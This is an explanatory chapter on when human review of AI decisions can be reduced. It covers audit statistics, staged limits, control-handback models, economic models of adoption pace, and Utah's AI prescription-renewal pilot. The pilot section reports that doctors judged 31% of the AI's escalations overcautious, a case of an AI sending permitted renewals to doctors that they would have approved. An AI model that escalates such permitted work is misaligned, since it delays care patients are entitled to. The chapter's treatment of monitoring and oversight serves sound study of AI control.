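The people in the trial may also differ from later users. Littlewood and Strigini note that a product's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If the insurer runs its trial on customers who file online, it learns little about those who send handwritten letters. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's old record adds to confidence in its safety in a new setting. With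 200 failure-free cases in the new setting, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free cases from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and further old cases would add little, even though dangerous situations are rarer in the new setting. These numbers come from a worked example, but they suggest that the insurer should focus on claims from the new customers.

Model updates raise the same problem, since old results apply to a version no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can restore the earlier confidence. Suppose the insurer's supplier replaces the model every three months. An audit of 200 claims a month then covers only 600 claims per version. If the new version gets 1% wrong, the audit will find about six errors, which gives an upper bound of nearly 2% on the error rate. That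 is above the break-even rate of 1.8%, so the audit can't show that the new version is good enough before the next one replaces it. The insurer needs a fresh trial of a few thousand claims after each major update, or a set of old claims with verified answers that the supplier has never seen.

The last mistake is to treat the reviewers' rate of agreement with the AI as its accuracy. If the AI gets 3% of claims wrong but inattentive clerks notice only a third of the errors, they correct about 1% of all claims. A manager who mistakes that 1% for the AI's error rate will wrongly conclude that review is no longer worth its cost, when the actual error rate is well above break-even and the clerks need to review more carefully.

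*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) describes a related problem called masking, in which corrections hide how weak the AI is. In Azevedo's example, the AI is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. Anyone who sees only the finished work will give the AI too much authority. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction. Checking the uncorrected results still requires reliable answers to compare them with, and the claims that the insurer's clerks decide by hand to stay in practice could provide them.

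### Limiting the volume at each stage

Because no trial can rule out rare, expensive errors, a sensible organisation limits the number of cases the AI can decide before anyone looks at the results. Let u be the upper bound on the rate of severe errors, L the loss from one, and A the loss that the organisation is prepared to accept at this stage. The limit is

N = A / (u·L)

Suppose the insurer accepts a loss of $60,000 from wrongful refusals that cost $20,000 each. After 1,250 reviewed claims without a wrongful refusal, u is 0.24%, so the AI may decide another 1,250 claims alone. If clerks check all of these afterwards and again find no wrongful refusals, the record grows to 2,500 claims and the next stage can be twice as large.

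| Claims so far without a severe error | Upper bound on severe errors | Claims allowed in the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1,250 |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 2,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10,000 |

After three stages, the AI could take on a full month's claims. If the clerks find one severe error among the first 2,500 claims, the bound rises to 0.19% and the next stage shrinks from 2,500 claims to about 1,580. If the clerks notice only 70% of severe errors, the initial bound is 0.34% instead of 0.24%, and the first stage should cover at most 875 claims.

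The $60,000 is an average at the highest plausible error rate, three severe errors per stage. At that rate, a stage still has about a 35% chance of more than three. For a firmer limit, the insurer could delay refusals for a week so that a clerk can reverse any mistaken ones, which would also reduce the cost of each error.

Each stage has to be long enough for the insurer to find errors. If it relies on customers' complaints to find them, and customers take two months to contest a refusal, three stages take six months, even though the claims themselves arrive in less than a month. Checking every refusal straight away takes more of the clerks' time but reduces the delay.

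Salako and Muhammad describe a similar approach, Bishop and colleagues' *confidence bootstrapping* for self-driving cars. The developer makes a cautious prediction for a limited period of future driving, and each period without a failure supports a prediction for a longer one. The risk stays small in the early periods, when the evidence is weakest.

Once the AI handles all claims, the insurer should keep auditing a sample and decide in advance which results will bring back the full check. For example, it could restore the check whenever the monthly audit of 200 claims finds five or more errors. If the AI's error rate stays at 1%, this will happen by chance about once every 19 months. If the rate rises to 3%, it will happen in about 71% of months, so the insurer will usually find out within a month or two. That assumes the auditor catches every error. If she catches only 70% of them, the 71%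 falls to about 41%. Such a small audit will rarely include a severe error, so the insurer also has to follow up complaints and lawsuits. It must also keep enough trained clerks to restore the full check.

Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for regulators. They want pilot studies before self-driving cars come into wide use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. Regulators would then use the results to change the safety requirements at scheduled reviews.

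### Two models of when to hand back control

A rule based on a monthly count ignores the order in which errors occur, but several errors in quick succession may be a sign that more will follow. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, then rely on the faulty file for its next decision. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, a statistical description of events that trigger further events:

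current incident rate = baseline rate + effects of past incidents

The effect of each incident fades with time. If each incident causes an average of 0.5 more, for example, one initial mistake leads to an average of two incidents in total, including the first.

A learning program finds the decision rule by trial and error. The rule's inputs are the project's current quality, the record of past incidents, who is in control, and the costs of human work, checking and handovers. It sets how urgently control should pass between the AI and the person, and how thoroughly the person should check while in charge. A cluster of incidents makes a human takeover more likely. As the effect of those incidents fades, the person checks less and the AI becomes more likely to regain control.

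In simulations, this policy did better than leaving either the AI or the person in control throughout. When the AI started in control, a person was in control 0.9% of the time if incidents triggered few others, but 73.6% of the time if they triggered three times as many. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below its normal level to 25% above reduced the human share from 76% to about 14%.

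Yan and colleagues also examined real logs from coding agents and recorded runs of agents on test tasks. In both, past incidents helped predict further ones, which supports the idea that incidents cluster. But they tested the rule for switching control only in a simulator, where they assumed that checking prevents follow-on errors and that the supervisor learns of each incident immediately. The insurer may learn of a wrongful refusal two months later, and would then take back control too late.

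Azevedo models gradual drift, in which an AI's work gets worse as conditions change. His decision rule is to intervene before quality falls below an acceptable minimum. The time available is

time until intervention = quality buffer / drift per period

The buffer is the quality that the process can sustain, minus the minimum and a deduction for the process's complexity. In a partly reconstructed software workflow, he estimates the sustainable quality at 0.86, the minimum at 0.75 and the deduction at 0.046, which leaves a buffer of 0.064. With a drift of 0.012 per period, a person should step in after about 5.3 periods. If the buffer is zero or negative, the organisation shouldn't delegate the work until it has improved the process.

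In simulations, doubling the drift halved the time, as the formula predicts, but the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. Azevedo acknowledges that these tests used synthetic data. His formula, like Yan and colleagues' switching rule, still needs testing in real organisations.

If the insurer's AI gets 1% of claims wrong and the limit is 1.8%, the buffer is 0.8 percentage points. If the error rate rises by 0.1 points a month, the insurer has eight months before it reaches the limit, ignoring the deduction for complexity. But in monthly audits of 200 claims, chance alone typically moves the measured error rate by about 0.7 points between audits, so most of the eight months could pass before the insurer could tell that the AI was getting worse.

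## How fast a society should adopt while it is still learning

An insurer that drops its human check too early can rehire the clerks and pay for the mistakes. A society may find this harder to reverse, because if every insurer, benefits office and court had let its reviewers go, there might be nobody left to rehire. Some harms, such as disinformation or large-scale fraud, also fall on people outside the organisation that uses the AI, so its audits won't show them. Economists have therefore studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Two papers from 2024 give nearly opposite advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

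### The value of waiting

Suppose a country is considering whether to let AI settle insurance and benefit claims without review. Autonomous use would save $10 billion in each of two five-year periods (all numbers here are invented). But there is a 20% chance that the software has a weakness that criminals can exploit on a large scale, which would cost $40 billion per period. Nobody knows yet whether the weakness exists, but researchers will have found out by the start of the second period.

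If the country adopts now and can't go back, it gains an average of 10 − 0.2 × 40 = $2 billion per period, or $4 billion in total. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period and adopts in the second only if the software is safe. This gives it an 80% chance of saving $10 billion, for an average gain of $8 billion. Waiting is better, even though adoption has a positive expected value in both periods.

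Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. By waiting, the country gives up $2 billion in the first period but avoids a 20% chance of a $30 billion net loss in the second, an expected saving of $6 billion.

The result depends on whether the country can go back to using clerks. If it always can, adopting now is worth $10 billion, because the country gains $2 billion in the first period and keeps the software afterwards only if the software is safe. If there is a chance η that the country can't go back, adopting now is worth $(10 − 6η) billion, so waiting is better only if η is above one third.

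Forgone output lowers the value of waiting. If autonomous use saved $15 billion per period instead of $10 billion, adopting permanently would be worth $14 billion and waiting only $12 billion. Waiting can also lead to deaths, as in a RAND estimate for driverless cars described in a later section.

Postponing a decision doesn't always create option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, gives three conditions for it to do so: a credible right to act later, a limit on losses, and a real decision to make then.

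### Why adoption should start slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some can't switch back. For example, schools that rely on chatbots might be unable to give them up even after it became clear that students were learning less.

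An imaginary planner decides when each sector should switch, and wants the highest expected output after subtracting damage. She learns simply because time passes. Suppose she starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if one is coming, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, she would lower that chance to about 8%.

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

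αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη · [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. Qₒ is the quality of the old technology, Qₙ is the quality of the new one, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector.

The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The planner currently believes with probability μ that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive at a yearly rate of λ, so μλ is roughly the chance that it strikes within a year. There is then a probability η that the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck. The sector loses the output it would have had from the old technology and suffers damage of δQₙ a year from the new one, which produces only αQₙ. Dividing by ρ − g, where ρ is the discount rate, gives the present value of a yearly amount that grows at rate g. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly assume that δ is at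 least as large as α, so that after a disaster the new technology does at least as much harm as good.

As the new technology's advantage grows and the planner comes to see a disaster as less likely, more sectors meet the condition, starting with those that would suffer the least damage. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4% and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. Damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output. The table shows the share of sectors that should have switched, calculated from their condition.

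| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The path is convex, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The expected loss is proportional to the damage multiplied by the probability the planner assigns to it, so each time that probability halves, she can accept sectors with roughly twice the net damage. Three halvings might raise the acceptable level from 0.5 to 1, then to 2, then to 4, and each step admits more sectors than the last. This pattern depends on how sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if sectors differ in how well the technology suits them rather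 than in the damage, learning tends to make adoption fast at first and slower later.

### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In the example, the better technology should spread more slowly. At 2.6% growth, every sector should have switched after a little over 40 years, but at 3.8% the switch should take almost 60. One reason is that damage increases with the technology's quality. An AI that writes better also writes better disinformation, so faster growth makes a disaster worse.

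The other reason to adopt slowly is that if a technology will be enormously valuable for centuries, a few years of waiting matter little compared with the risk of a permanent mistake. A permanent net loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8%. A year's delay costs only that year's extra output.

This result is more fragile than the case for starting slowly. Faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. It also speeds up adoption if damage stays fixed as the technology improves. The result also depends on growth being close to the discount rate. If the discount rate in the example is 5% instead of 4%, faster growth no longer delays full adoption, which takes about 36 years at the slower growth rate and 32 at the faster one.

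The other inputs are rough too. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from the lower half of a consultancy's forecast. They set the initial chance of disaster at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to account for lesser harms. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about such values, so 40 or 60 years shouldn't serve as a policy target.

### Private incentives and rules for sectors

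Firms make the same calculation as the planner but count only the damage they bear themselves. In one illustration, a firm bears the square root of the social damage, so it counts only 2 units of damage in a sector where society would suffer 4. Firms then reach full adoption after about 30 years at the slower growth rate and 40 at the faster one, more than a decade too early in both cases.

Companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to adopt AI that spreads disinformation, when a planner acting for society would want the platform to be among the last.

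A tax on each sector's use of the technology would correct both the pace of adoption and the order in which sectors adopt if it equalled the expected harm that firms ignore. But the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set it. A uniform tax requires less knowledge and would delay adoption, but it can't change the order. It can fully solve the problem only if the sectors that harm society most also bear the most harm themselves.

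Acemoglu and Lensman consider a rule called a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential harm may adopt the technology freely and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation if firms bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a tax is generally better still. The regulator still has to know which sectors are the most dangerous. The EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on high-risk uses, relies on similar knowledge.

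### When harm shows only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people can discover the harm only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

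This changes the claims example if the software's weakness is revealed only when criminals attack a system in operation. In that case, a country that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so its best option is to adopt anyway, for an expected gain of $2 billion.

| Choice in the first period | Value if the weakness comes to light over time | Value if it comes to light only in use |
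|---|---|---|
| Wait | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Adopt, with a way back | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Adopt, with no way back | $4 billion | $4 billion |

If a country can reverse adoption, it can make sense to accept an expected loss at first. When the chance of harm is 30%, adoption loses an average of $2 billion in the first period. The country can then stop if the software is harmful, and otherwise saves another $10 billion, for an average gain of $7 billion. With these numbers, adopting now is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. If the country learned nothing from using the software, the limit would be 25%.

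When adoption can't be reversed, learning from use can slow it down or speed it up. At a 20% chance of harm, the country should adopt AI in two thirds of the economy, a choice worth about $4.7 billion. It should wait in the last third because a warning is useful only where the country can still decide not to adopt. At a 27% chance, it would adopt nowhere if it could learn nothing from use, but the chance to learn makes it worth adopting in about 45% of the economy. Above about 29%, it should not start.

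*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal *Economic Policy*, concludes that there is no reason to delay adoption if people can learn about harms only through real-world use. In Gans's model, this holds in general only if society can reverse adoption. Gans is more careful in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion piece that recommends more small-scale experiments while society can still limit the damage.

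The two papers disagree about whether learning depends on use, so irreversibility alone does not explain their difference. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on use. They describe this as a simplification, but they think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future research.

Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and accepts that it works for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A school trial might show that students cheat with AI, but not how teachers and students would adapt over several years.

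Each assumption seems right for some harms. An insurer can find many of its AI's ordinary errors by running it on old claims, and can hire experts to look for ways to cheat it. But the insurer can't learn from old claims how customers will behave once they know that no clerk reads their forms. A government that wants to delay adoption should therefore specify which harms it expects to learn about in the meantime, and pay for the research. If nobody does the research, waiting is worth only $2 billion in the example, even if research could have found the weakness.

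Gans also considers spending on ways to limit harm, such as better cyber security or retraining for people who lose their jobs. If society can discover the harm only through use and can reverse adoption, such spending makes early adoption less important for learning. If tests can reveal the harm but adoption is irreversible, the spending gives society a reason to adopt sooner.

### Supervised use as a third choice

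Neither paper includes an advisory role for AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector uses either the old technology or the new one. Gans varies how much of the economy adopts AI but not how closely people supervise it. Yet supervised use produces some output and some information, and it keeps clerks in place so they can take over again.

Suppose the country lets AI propose decisions on claims in the first period and has clerks approve each one. After paying the clerks, it saves $4 billion instead of $10 billion. If the software has the weakness, the clerks limit the cost of fraud to $5 billion. The expected gain is therefore 4 − 0.2 × 5 = $3 billion. If the weakness exists, the trial reveals it with probability r. The country then stops using the software, and otherwise it moves to autonomous use in the second period. The whole plan is worth

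3 + 8 − 6(1 − r) = 5 + 6r

billion dollars. The last term on the left is the expected loss from a weakness that the trial misses. If the trial reveals nothing at all, the country does better to keep the clerks for the second period and earn another $3 billion.

| First period, if the weakness comes to light only in use | Autonomous use can be undone | Autonomous use is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $2 billion | $2 billion |
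| Autonomous use everywhere | $10 billion | $10 billion − $6 billion = $4 billion |
| Supervised use that reveals 90% of weaknesses | $10.4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Supervised use that reveals 50% | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Supervised use that reveals none | $6 billion | $6 billion |

Supervised use is the best choice here if autonomous use is permanent, even if supervision reveals nothing. If the country can undo autonomous use, supervised use is best only if it has at least a five-in-six chance of revealing the weakness. If the chance is lower, the country learns more by letting the software run alone and stopping it if criminals succeed.

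Supervised use is also better than waiting if tests can find the weakness. It is worth $11 billion, against $8 billion for waiting, because the tests can continue while clerks review the software's decisions. In general, supervised use beats waiting if it brings a net gain in the first period, doesn't slow the research and leaves the country free to stop. A country that dismissed half its clerks during the trial might not be free to stop.

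The weak point is r, because review can hide how the software behaves alone. Criminals have little reason to attack a system while clerks read every claim before payment, and may start only after they hear that the clerks have gone. The trial can therefore run for years without revealing anything about large-scale fraud. The clerks' corrections can also mask the software's errors, as in Azevedo's example.

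A trial that reveals no problems is dangerous if the government takes it as proof of safety. Suppose the government believes the trial would reveal the weakness 90% of the time, when it would never reveal it. After a first period without problems, the government puts the chance of harm at 2.4%, although it is still 20%, and moves to autonomous use everywhere. If the weakness exists and the move can't be reversed, the country loses a net $30 billion in every later period.

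To avoid this mistake, the country could let the software act alone in one region and keep clerks in the others. Criminals could then attack the software, but the loss would be limited, and clerks from elsewhere could help if the region had to go back to using clerks. The region should be ordinary enough for the results to apply to the rest of the country. The insurer could do the same with a random share of its small claims.

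### Limited releases and the power to stop

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study limited releases of this kind, which they call beta tests. In their model, the chance that a test on n users produces useful information is

(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users at which information is certain and α, which has a different meaning here, is below 1. If α is 0.5, a test on 1% of κ has a 10% chance of producing information, and a test on 25% has a 50% chance. The first users therefore add the most. If the expected harm is too high for a full release but society can still withdraw the system, at least a small test is worthwhile. This ignores the fixed cost of running a test, which could make a very small one pointless.

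Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model before a wider release. They interpret this as a way to learn about the model's risks.

Guerreiro and colleagues also recommend that a regulator limit how many people use a system during testing, then use the results to approve it or order its withdrawal. Their reason is that developers bear only part of the harm and may be more optimistic about it than the rest of society. Making developers pay for any damage works if everyone agrees on the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. The right upfront tax would depend on the developer's private beliefs, and a developer could lower it by pretending to be more pessimistic.

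Gans favours liability more strongly. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024, revised 2025) models two competing technologies whose harms come to light mainly in use. It finds that making developers pay for harm often works better than restrictions in advance, because developers then consider possible harm when they choose what to develop. The argument is less convincing if developers underestimate the harm or couldn't afford to pay for it. But Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, their policy could block a useful system and still be the right decision in their model.

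A regulator may also not know what developers have learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for rules that work reasonably well in the worst case. They favour quotas that the regulator adjusts as it learns. They also show that a simple tax on research can perform badly if a developer learns nothing at first and later receives only occasional bad news.

Guerreiro and colleagues see no value in a test if release is irreversible, because in their model the results then can't affect any later decision. That conclusion is too strict for a test in one region. Even if that region could never go back, the others could take its experience as a warning, as in Gans's model.

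But somebody must be willing to act on the warning, which is harder if firms or states are competing to be first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly argues that a pilot's value to a company comes from what it adds to a later decision. In the claims example, a supervised trial that reveals 90% of weaknesses is worth $10.4 billion, but $5 billion if the country moves to autonomous use whatever the trial finds.

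## How medical regulators and hospitals decide to remove a reviewer

In most places, only a licensed person may renew a prescription or sign off a scan, so an AI can't do either alone until a regulator or a hospital allows it. Utah is phasing in AI prescription renewals, with less review once doctors have checked the AI's decisions for a set number of patients. Researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial of AI-guided breast screening with more than 100,000 women. A Lithuanian company had its X-ray software certified as a medical device that can report some scans without a radiologist.

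### Utah's legal waiver

Doctronic is an American company whose AI chatbot answers health questions and whose doctors see patients by video. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot with the company and described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The AI can grant another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed prescriber has already chosen, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

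A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product and reports the results. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on prescriptions the AI renews. Patients can still sue, federal law still applies, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

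The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, and the list contains no injections.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The AI compares this with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If everything fits the guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued it. If the records conflict or the case looks complicated, the AI sends it to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

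### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

Published accounts disagree with this table on two points. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and a law firm's analysis, JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, both report that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they check only 10% of cases in phase 2. The signed agreement settles both points. It counts 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take, and requires doctors to review every decision in phase 2 and a sample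 of decisions from phase 3 on.

Counting by class would have been much stricter. The drug list has nine classes, so doctors would have had to review 2,250 renewals in advance, including 250 for drugs that prevent blood clots. Under the actual rule, the AI could leave phase 1 after doctors had reviewed renewals for only a few patients on those drugs.

Autonomous use begins in phase 2, because a patient may take the drug before a doctor reads the file. Doctronic has to report how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with the AI, but the company's agreement with the state sets no minimum for either rate. The state has promised to require "consistent safety" before Doctronic moves to the next phase, so officials will have to decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results.

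### What the first five months showed

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious.

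Out of 100 requests, the AI would renew 72, and the first doctor would question six or seven of those renewals. After the second look, about two would still be in doubt. The AI would escalate the other 28, about nine of which a doctor would have approved without hesitation.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the company wants to leave phase 1. The press accounts don't give the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If Doctronic had not yet reached the 250-patient limit, the percentages come from fewer than 250 patients.

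The 97% is also less impressive than it looks, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. This step could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The second doctor would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved if she had read them too. The 91% is the fairer figure, but it still measures only agreement, and doctors can agree with a mistake, particularly if they skim.

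They also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewing doctor might not have known about it. The results therefore provide little evidence about the AI's omissions, a kind of error that the AI reviewers in Litvak's test also missed.

Other findings were more reassuring. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences of opinion. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious harm reported by Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who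 tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards protected ordinary users.

At that point, the state's only evidence of benefits was anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. It had planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

### What 250 patients can rule out

If doctors find no serious error in the first 250 patients, then by the rule of three the AI is unlikely to make such an error in more than 1.2% of cases. The doctors would almost certainly have caught a system that was dangerous for one patient in 20, provided they recognised the danger.

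A rarer danger could easily go undetected. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would get through phase 1 without a serious error 78% of the time, and through both phases 29% of the time. If it then handled 10,000 patients a year, it would seriously harm about ten of them.

The evidence is even weaker for particular drugs. If 4% of patients ask for a blood thinner, phase 1 includes ten of them. After ten cases without an error, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. Doctors could reduce this uncertainty by continuing to approve each blood thinner renewal in advance while the AI renewed allergy tablets on its own.

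Phase 3 would not find many errors either. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two doctors would have questioned 3% of them, 30 renewals are doubtful. A monthly review of 5–10% of all renewals would include two or three of those.

### The dispute over suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to immediately suspend the pilot. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the treatment still works. Patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

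The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it was not safe enough. They invited the board to review the data and later proposals, but complained that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

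This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since phase 1 adds an AI but keeps the doctor's approval. It doesn't answer the objection to phases 2 and 3, when patients would receive drugs without a doctor's approval. The American College of Physicians raised that objection in a letter urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe and effective.

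Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, took a more favourable view in a commentary for the journal *JAMA Health Forum*. She thinks the shortage of doctors is a reason to take the pilot seriously, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But she criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, and found it unclear who would be responsible for the AI's mistakes, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. Doctors also use an expiring prescription as a chance to see the patient and check for other problems, and they lose that chance when an AI renews it.

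Officials have since acted on some of this, including by arranging an independent evaluation. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that Doctronic delete a clause denying liability for malpractice and exempt renewals from a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the company also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

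Mello also warned about scope creep, in which a company changes or extends an accepted system without the scrutiny it received at the start. Doctronic's leaders have told Fierce Healthcare that they can tune the AI to approve more requests, since doctors found it overcautious, and that they hope to add injectable drugs later. If the AI renewed every request that doctors thought it was overcautious to escalate, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But it has no record of approving those requests, because it escalates them. A changed model would need new evidence, but the agreement has no clause that restarts the count of 250 patients after a change.

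### The case for access

The state argues that the pilot is needed because many patients have no good alternative. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Research has linked failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Hospitals expect the shortage to get worse. When the state announced further AI pilots in October 2026, an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

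AI renewals could prevent only a fraction of the 125,000 deaths. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. Other patients forget to take their medicine or stop because of side effects.

Conventional prescription renewals get less scrutiny than the licensing board's letter implies. According to the memorandum, clinicians often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could do better than a rushed doctor, but the pilot has not compared the two.

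The memorandum acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but doesn't reliably show whether her kidneys are failing or her blood pressure has dropped. Those facts are in her medical records, and they matter most for the chronic conditions that Doctronic treats. The office considered requiring access to the records, but decided to have Doctronic encourage patients to grant it and ask those who refuse why. A requirement would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, the group that the pilot is supposed to help.

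To justify this, officials argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. But in the same memorandum, they proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test. They also proposed removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, from the list. The list evidently did include drugs that needed more care. Officials later told the licensing board that one drug had been removed from the list.

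A patient in phase 1 already avoids the wait for an appointment, since a doctor only has to approve the AI's proposal. Removing the doctor would mainly save the doctor's time and any remaining delay. Saving the doctor's time may still determine whether the service stays in business. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, and if a doctor costs $120 an hour, that covers two minutes of review and leaves nothing for other expenses. Without the doctor, the company could serve far more people at that price, so the harm from delay depends on how many patients the reviewers now turn away or keep waiting, which the published figures don't include.

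### From renewals to new prescriptions

In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reported that the company was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch, and the state does not appear to have announced phase 2 since then. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October 2026, but Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year. Without it, there would have been almost no time for the later phases.

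In October, the state announced that it had approved three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. The most ambitious pilot is Nolla Health's, in which an AI examines photographs of a patient's face and writes a first prescription for acne. It can choose only from approved creams and gels and may not treat severe cases.

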